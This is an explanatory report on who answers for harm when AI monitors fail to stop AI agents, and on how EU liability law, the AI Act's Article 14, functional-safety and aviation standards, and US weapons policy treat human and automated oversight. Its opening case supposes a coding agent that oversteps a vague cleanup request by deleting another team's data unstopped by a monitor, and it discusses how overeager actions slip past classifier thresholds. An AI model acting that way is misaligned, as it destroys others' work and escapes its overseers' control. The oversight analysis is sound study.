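Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old files on a shared server. The agent deletes another team's data, and the AI monitor does not stop it. The user wrote a vague request, the employer switched on the monitor, and the AI company decided what the monitor checks. Nobody approved the deletion. Investigators who look for the person closest to the deletion will probably find the user, who may have had no reason to expect it.

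The people with the most power to prevent this kind of harm made their decisions months earlier. In Claude Code, for instance, Anthropic chose not to send edits inside the project folder to the classifier. If such an edit destroys something valuable, that decision allowed it, and investigators can identify the decision even if nobody can fully explain the models. To do so, they need records of both the monitor and the agent.

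| Question after the failure | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the user allow? | The full request, the permissions and any changes to them |
| What did the agent do? | Every command and its effect, in a log the agent can't edit |
| What did the monitor know? | The exact material it received, with a note of anything filtered out |
| Why did the action go through? | The monitor's version, instructions, score and threshold, or a note that it never checked the action |
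| Did anyone receive a warning? | When each alarm reached a person and what that person did |
| Who accepted the risk? | Who set the threshold or granted the exception, and which error rates they relied on |

The score matters because very different failures can all be recorded as "allowed". Suppose a monitor blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. If the deletion scored 0.48, a slightly lower threshold would have stopped it. If it scored 0.02, the monitor rated it as almost harmless, and moving the threshold would have made little difference.

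Someone also has to be responsible for that threshold, because setting it means weighing harm to some people against convenience for others. The second stage of Claude Code's classifier, for example, greatly reduced false alarms but let more overeager actions through. That may well be a sensible tradeoff, but a product team deciding alone has a reason to choose a lenient threshold, because it hears about every false alarm from annoyed users and may never hear about a miss.

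The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the EU's code for general-purpose AI asks companies to divide this work among four roles: risk ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. For an AI monitor, the product's senior manager could own the threshold, a separate safety team could measure misses, internal auditors could check those measurements, and a board committee could oversee them all. The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which matters because a person who owns the threshold but lacks the resources to test it would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

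### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was at fault. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the victim has to prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them. For compensation, this avoids much of Matthias's problem, because it doesn't matter whether the manufacturer could have predicted the particular error.

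That principle dates from 1985, but the new directive explicitly applies it to software, including AI systems. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that a manufacturer may also be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from updates or machine learning under its control. The manufacturer in Matthias's lift example could therefore no longer escape liability just because the lift learned the faulty behavior after installation.

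Victims also get help proving their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. An AI company that keeps no usable records of its monitor may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

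Victims' claims still depend on what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive doesn't set an acceptable miss rate, so if a company discloses that its monitor misses 17% of overeager actions, a court will have to decide whether one more miss is a defect or only the performance the company described.

Many failures of AI agents will fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not data used only for work. A company whose production database is deleted by an agent must therefore rely on its contract or on other national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that the directive doesn't cover lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses.

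The rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. By June, ten countries had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself when suing a private company.

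Strict liability determines who pays, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a company rich enough to pay may have little reason to change. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers, not to the hospital or employer that used the AI badly. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue such users for negligence, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

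## What do laws and safety standards require?

Laws on AI mostly require a capable person to oversee the system, while engineering standards mostly require a capable monitor. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, but the Act sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. The main functional-safety standard sets numerical limits for the equipment that prevents accidents and keeps the AI out of that equipment. None of the rules compared here accepts an opaque AI monitor as the only safeguard.

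### What Article 14 asks of a person

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
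- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". None of them requires a person to approve each action, so a provider could comply by using either human command or a person as backup. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that oversight measures can include built-in limits that the AI cannot override. The airspace boundary around an unmanned aircraft is one such limit.

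The Act doesn't require a full explanation of the AI either. A radiologist can know that the brain-scan software tends to miss very faint bleeds without knowing how the network produces its results.

The Act's wording on automation bias is weak. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, and a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. A regulator could reply that oversight isn't effective if users still accept most of the system's errors. The Act supports both arguments because it requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to measure it.

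Organisations that use the AI have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. But a hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software, then schedule more scans than the radiologist can check carefully. It is debatable whether that radiologist would have the "necessary support".

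### Which systems, and from when

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

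| System | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software that reads brain scans or mammograms | Usually, from 2 August 2028 |
| Remote face recognition | Yes, from 2 December 2027, with an extra two-person rule |
| AI in cars and aircraft | Not directly; lawmakers must take its requirements into account in the rules for those vehicles |
| AI in factory machines | Not directly; the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
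| Coding agents | Usually not, unless someone uses the agent for a listed high-risk purpose |

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027, and the medical software in the first row may then be subject to somewhat different rules.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic, however, could buy scan software in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14.

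A company can't avoid these rules by adding a person to approve the output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

### What the technical standards have to settle

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to react, how many systems one person may supervise, or how many wrong outputs that person must catch. Manheim and Homewood observe that this leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. They also cite a warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell", which fairly describes someone who clicks through 200 approval prompts in a day.

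The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but if the Commission has formally cited a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes several of the missing subjects. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. By Manheim and Homewood's definitions, review after the event is oversight without control, because it comes too late to prevent the harm.

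The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond Article 14's call for awareness. The clause is less than a page long, so it probably leaves much of the test's design to the provider. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* states that the document is not specific to any sector. A standard this general could hardly avoid leaving much to the provider, because a miss rate that is tolerable in credit scoring may be far too high in cancer screening.

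DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that receives a positive response can skip the final vote, which could make the next steps quick. In that case, the committee deals with the comments in the next version, so the first version may keep weaknesses that reviewers have pointed out.

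In late October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were about to open the consultation on a related standard, EN 18286 on quality management. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable under the AI Act on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would be ready around July 2027, leaving providers about five months before the first deadline.

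CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists human oversight among the subjects EN 18286 addresses. But a quality management standard mainly governs how a company organises its work. A company can have excellent procedures for designing an approval screen without knowing how many errors the screen's users miss.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

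The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how often both reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose one false match in ten shows a close lookalike, and each reviewer, judging independently, wrongly confirms 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each reviewer then confirms 10% of false matches, and both confirm about 3.3%, so the second reviewer catches about two-thirds of the first reviewer's errors.

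That is still a large improvement, provided the second person judges independently. If the screen shows that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the second reviewer may agree without checking. The draft standard has clauses on reviewers' independence and on preventing the software from releasing unreviewed identifications.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match there can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so this wide exception removes the second check where an error can do some of the most harm.

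### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act doesn't cover military AI. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Under this phrase, a commander may exercise the required judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, so a person need not approve each shot. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level can vary by weapon, by kind of warfare and even by function within one weapon. In the terms used here, the directive permits human command but doesn't require it.

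The directive is more specific about the weapon. Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. This is close to the runtime assurance rule that a machine must stay within a boundary or hand over control to something safer. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must go through testing again.

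Senior officials must also approve the autonomous weapons the directive covers, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive dates from 2012. Its 2023 revision was still current in spring 2026, but congressional supervision had changed. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to an AI agent that breaks into computer systems.

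The word "appropriate" is so flexible that it is hard to say what would violate the requirement. Defenders of the directive can reply that no single amount of human judgement suits both a missile interceptor, which has seconds to react, and an aircraft that searches for targets for hours. That is a good reason to avoid one fixed rule for all weapons, but it does less to justify not publishing what the operator of each type of weapon must know and how long they have to intervene.

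### Leaving the AI outside the safety function

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, separates the equipment that runs a machine from the safety functions that keep the machine from hurting people. For example, a controller plans an industrial robot's movements, while a separate safety function cuts the robot's power when someone opens its safety gate.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are:

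| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The ordinary controller can stay outside this system if it is separate from and independent of the safety functions. Its makers then don't have to develop it to any SIL, but they may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good they believe it is. This suits an opaque AI well, because its makers can use it without proving that it is safe, as long as they don't take credit for assuming that it is.

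The AI's error rate still affects the accident rate. Suppose an AI controller makes a dangerous error once in ten years and the safety function fails on one demand in 1,000. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. If the AI makes dangerous errors once a year after retraining, the accident rate rises tenfold, even though the safety function hasn't changed. A manufacturer therefore has to keep counting how often the safety function is triggered.

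ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, applies this thinking to AI. As Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, the report covers non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. It also covers AI inside the safety function, and distinguishes AI that engineers can assure with existing methods from AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would contain requirements.

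Another ISO document, TS 8200, covers controllability, meaning whether someone or something outside the AI can observe it and take control. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that infrastructure operators should accept more autonomy only if they can monitor and interrupt the AI and transfer control in time. For tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, Sharma and Pursiainen rely on constraints and fallbacks built into the system, which is also the functional-safety approach.

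A safety function, like the simple monitors in runtime assurance, needs a measurable condition to trigger it, such as an open gate or excessive pressure. This approach therefore can't catch a misread scan.

### Aircraft: bounded functions and divided authority

ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for runtime assurance in aircraft. The 2017 version covered drones, and the 2021 version widened the scope to aircraft in general. The standard lets designers include a function too complex to verify by the usual methods, as long as other components keep its behaviour within safe bounds. These components are the monitor, switch and backups of the Simplex architecture, plus an input manager. The standard calls the backups recovery functions, and the input manager checks the data that they and the monitor receive.

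Designers must assure these parts more strictly when a failure could do more harm. If a failure of the whole arrangement could destroy an airliner, the monitor and recovery functions have to meet the target for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours. The standard therefore moves the proof to components that engineers can understand, without reducing the total amount. The input manager is there because bad data can defeat even a verified monitor.

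In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems by how they divide authority between the person and the AI, using three levels with two sublevels each.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Provides information or supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
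| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial; the person can take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None during operation |

Software that suggests a diversion airport would be at level 1B. It would be at 2A if it also flew the aircraft there after the pilot chose the airport, and at 2B if it chose the airport itself while the pilot watched. The guidance adds requirements as the AI's role grows, especially for how the person and the AI communicate and share the work. The level of assurance required also depends on how much harm a failure of the AI could do. The detailed objectives cover only levels 1 and 2.

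EASA also accepts that engineers may be unable to explain an AI system's behavior well enough. For the remaining risk, its guidance suggests monitoring the AI's output and switching to a traditional backup. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications based on this approach. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components, so Article 14's requirements may still apply in the cockpit through those rules.

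Of the rules compared here, EASA's scheme comes closest to combining the two approaches. It includes an assessment of what the person can still do and the option of a technical backup where the AI itself can't be fully assured.

### Does an AI monitor count as oversight?

Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons", so an AI monitor can't be the overseer, but it can be one of the measures that help a person oversee the system. A monitor that blocks an action and calls someone would fit the draft standard's category of intervention after an alert.

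An AI monitor may also need human oversight. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system, or whose failure endangers people or property. If a company adds an AI monitor to prevent injuries in a product covered by the high-risk rules, the monitor may therefore count as a high-risk system. Someone must then be able to understand, override and stop it. This requirement is sensible for a monitor that can take control of the product, but it could also discourage companies from adding a monitor.

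Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, deals more directly with agents. This voluntary framework advises organisations to limit what agents can do and to require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight still works. It treats automated monitoring as an addition to human oversight, so it permits an AI monitor but keeps people accountable.

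| Rule | Binding? | What must be capable | Can an opaque AI monitor be the only safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Yes, from the new dates | A person | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the US Defense Department | Commanders and operators, and a tested weapon | No |
| IEC 61508 | Not by itself; laws and contracts may require it | The safety function | Not unless engineers can assure it to the required SIL |
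| ASTM F3269 | Not by itself; a regulator may accept it as a way to comply | The monitor, switch and recovery functions | Not unless engineers can assure it as strictly as the hazard demands |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | No | The person and the AI, depending on the level | No, at the levels it covers in detail |
| Singapore's framework | No | A person, with automated monitoring as an addition | No |

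The engineering standards reject an opaque monitor because nobody can yet show that it is reliable enough. The legal rules would exclude it as the sole overseer even if someone showed that it was. In coding, Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did, yet under a rule like Article 14 only the testers could be the overseers. A good argument for such a rule is that a person can answer for a decision and notice a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, though the rule does not make the person better at catching dangerous commands.

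### Abilities that the rules take for granted

Several requirements depend on abilities that people often lack in tests or real accidents.

| What the rule assumes | What happened in practice |
|---|---|
| A person who is aware of automation bias can resist it | Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| Interpretation tools help a person judge the output | In experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice |
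| A person can override the system "in any particular situation" | Testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands |
| A person can stop the system before it does harm | In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had just under two seconds |
| A second person will catch the first one's errors | German screening found only about 70% of cancers, although two radiologists read each scan |

The evidence doesn't match every rule exactly. The mammography experiment did not test whether warning people about automation bias helps, and the screening figure measures missed tumours, not false face matches. The results are still a good reason to test these abilities before relying on them.

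*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a stop button, that the manual mentions automation bias and that the staff attended a course. A product could pass all three checks even if its users accept most of its wrong outputs.

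Experiments would be too expensive for every high-risk system, and a laboratory result may not hold in a busy hospital. A regulator could require them only for systems whose providers rely on a person to prevent serious injury. Those providers would have to report how often trained users reject wrong outputs under a normal workload, much as the maker of a safety function has to show how often the function fails when needed.
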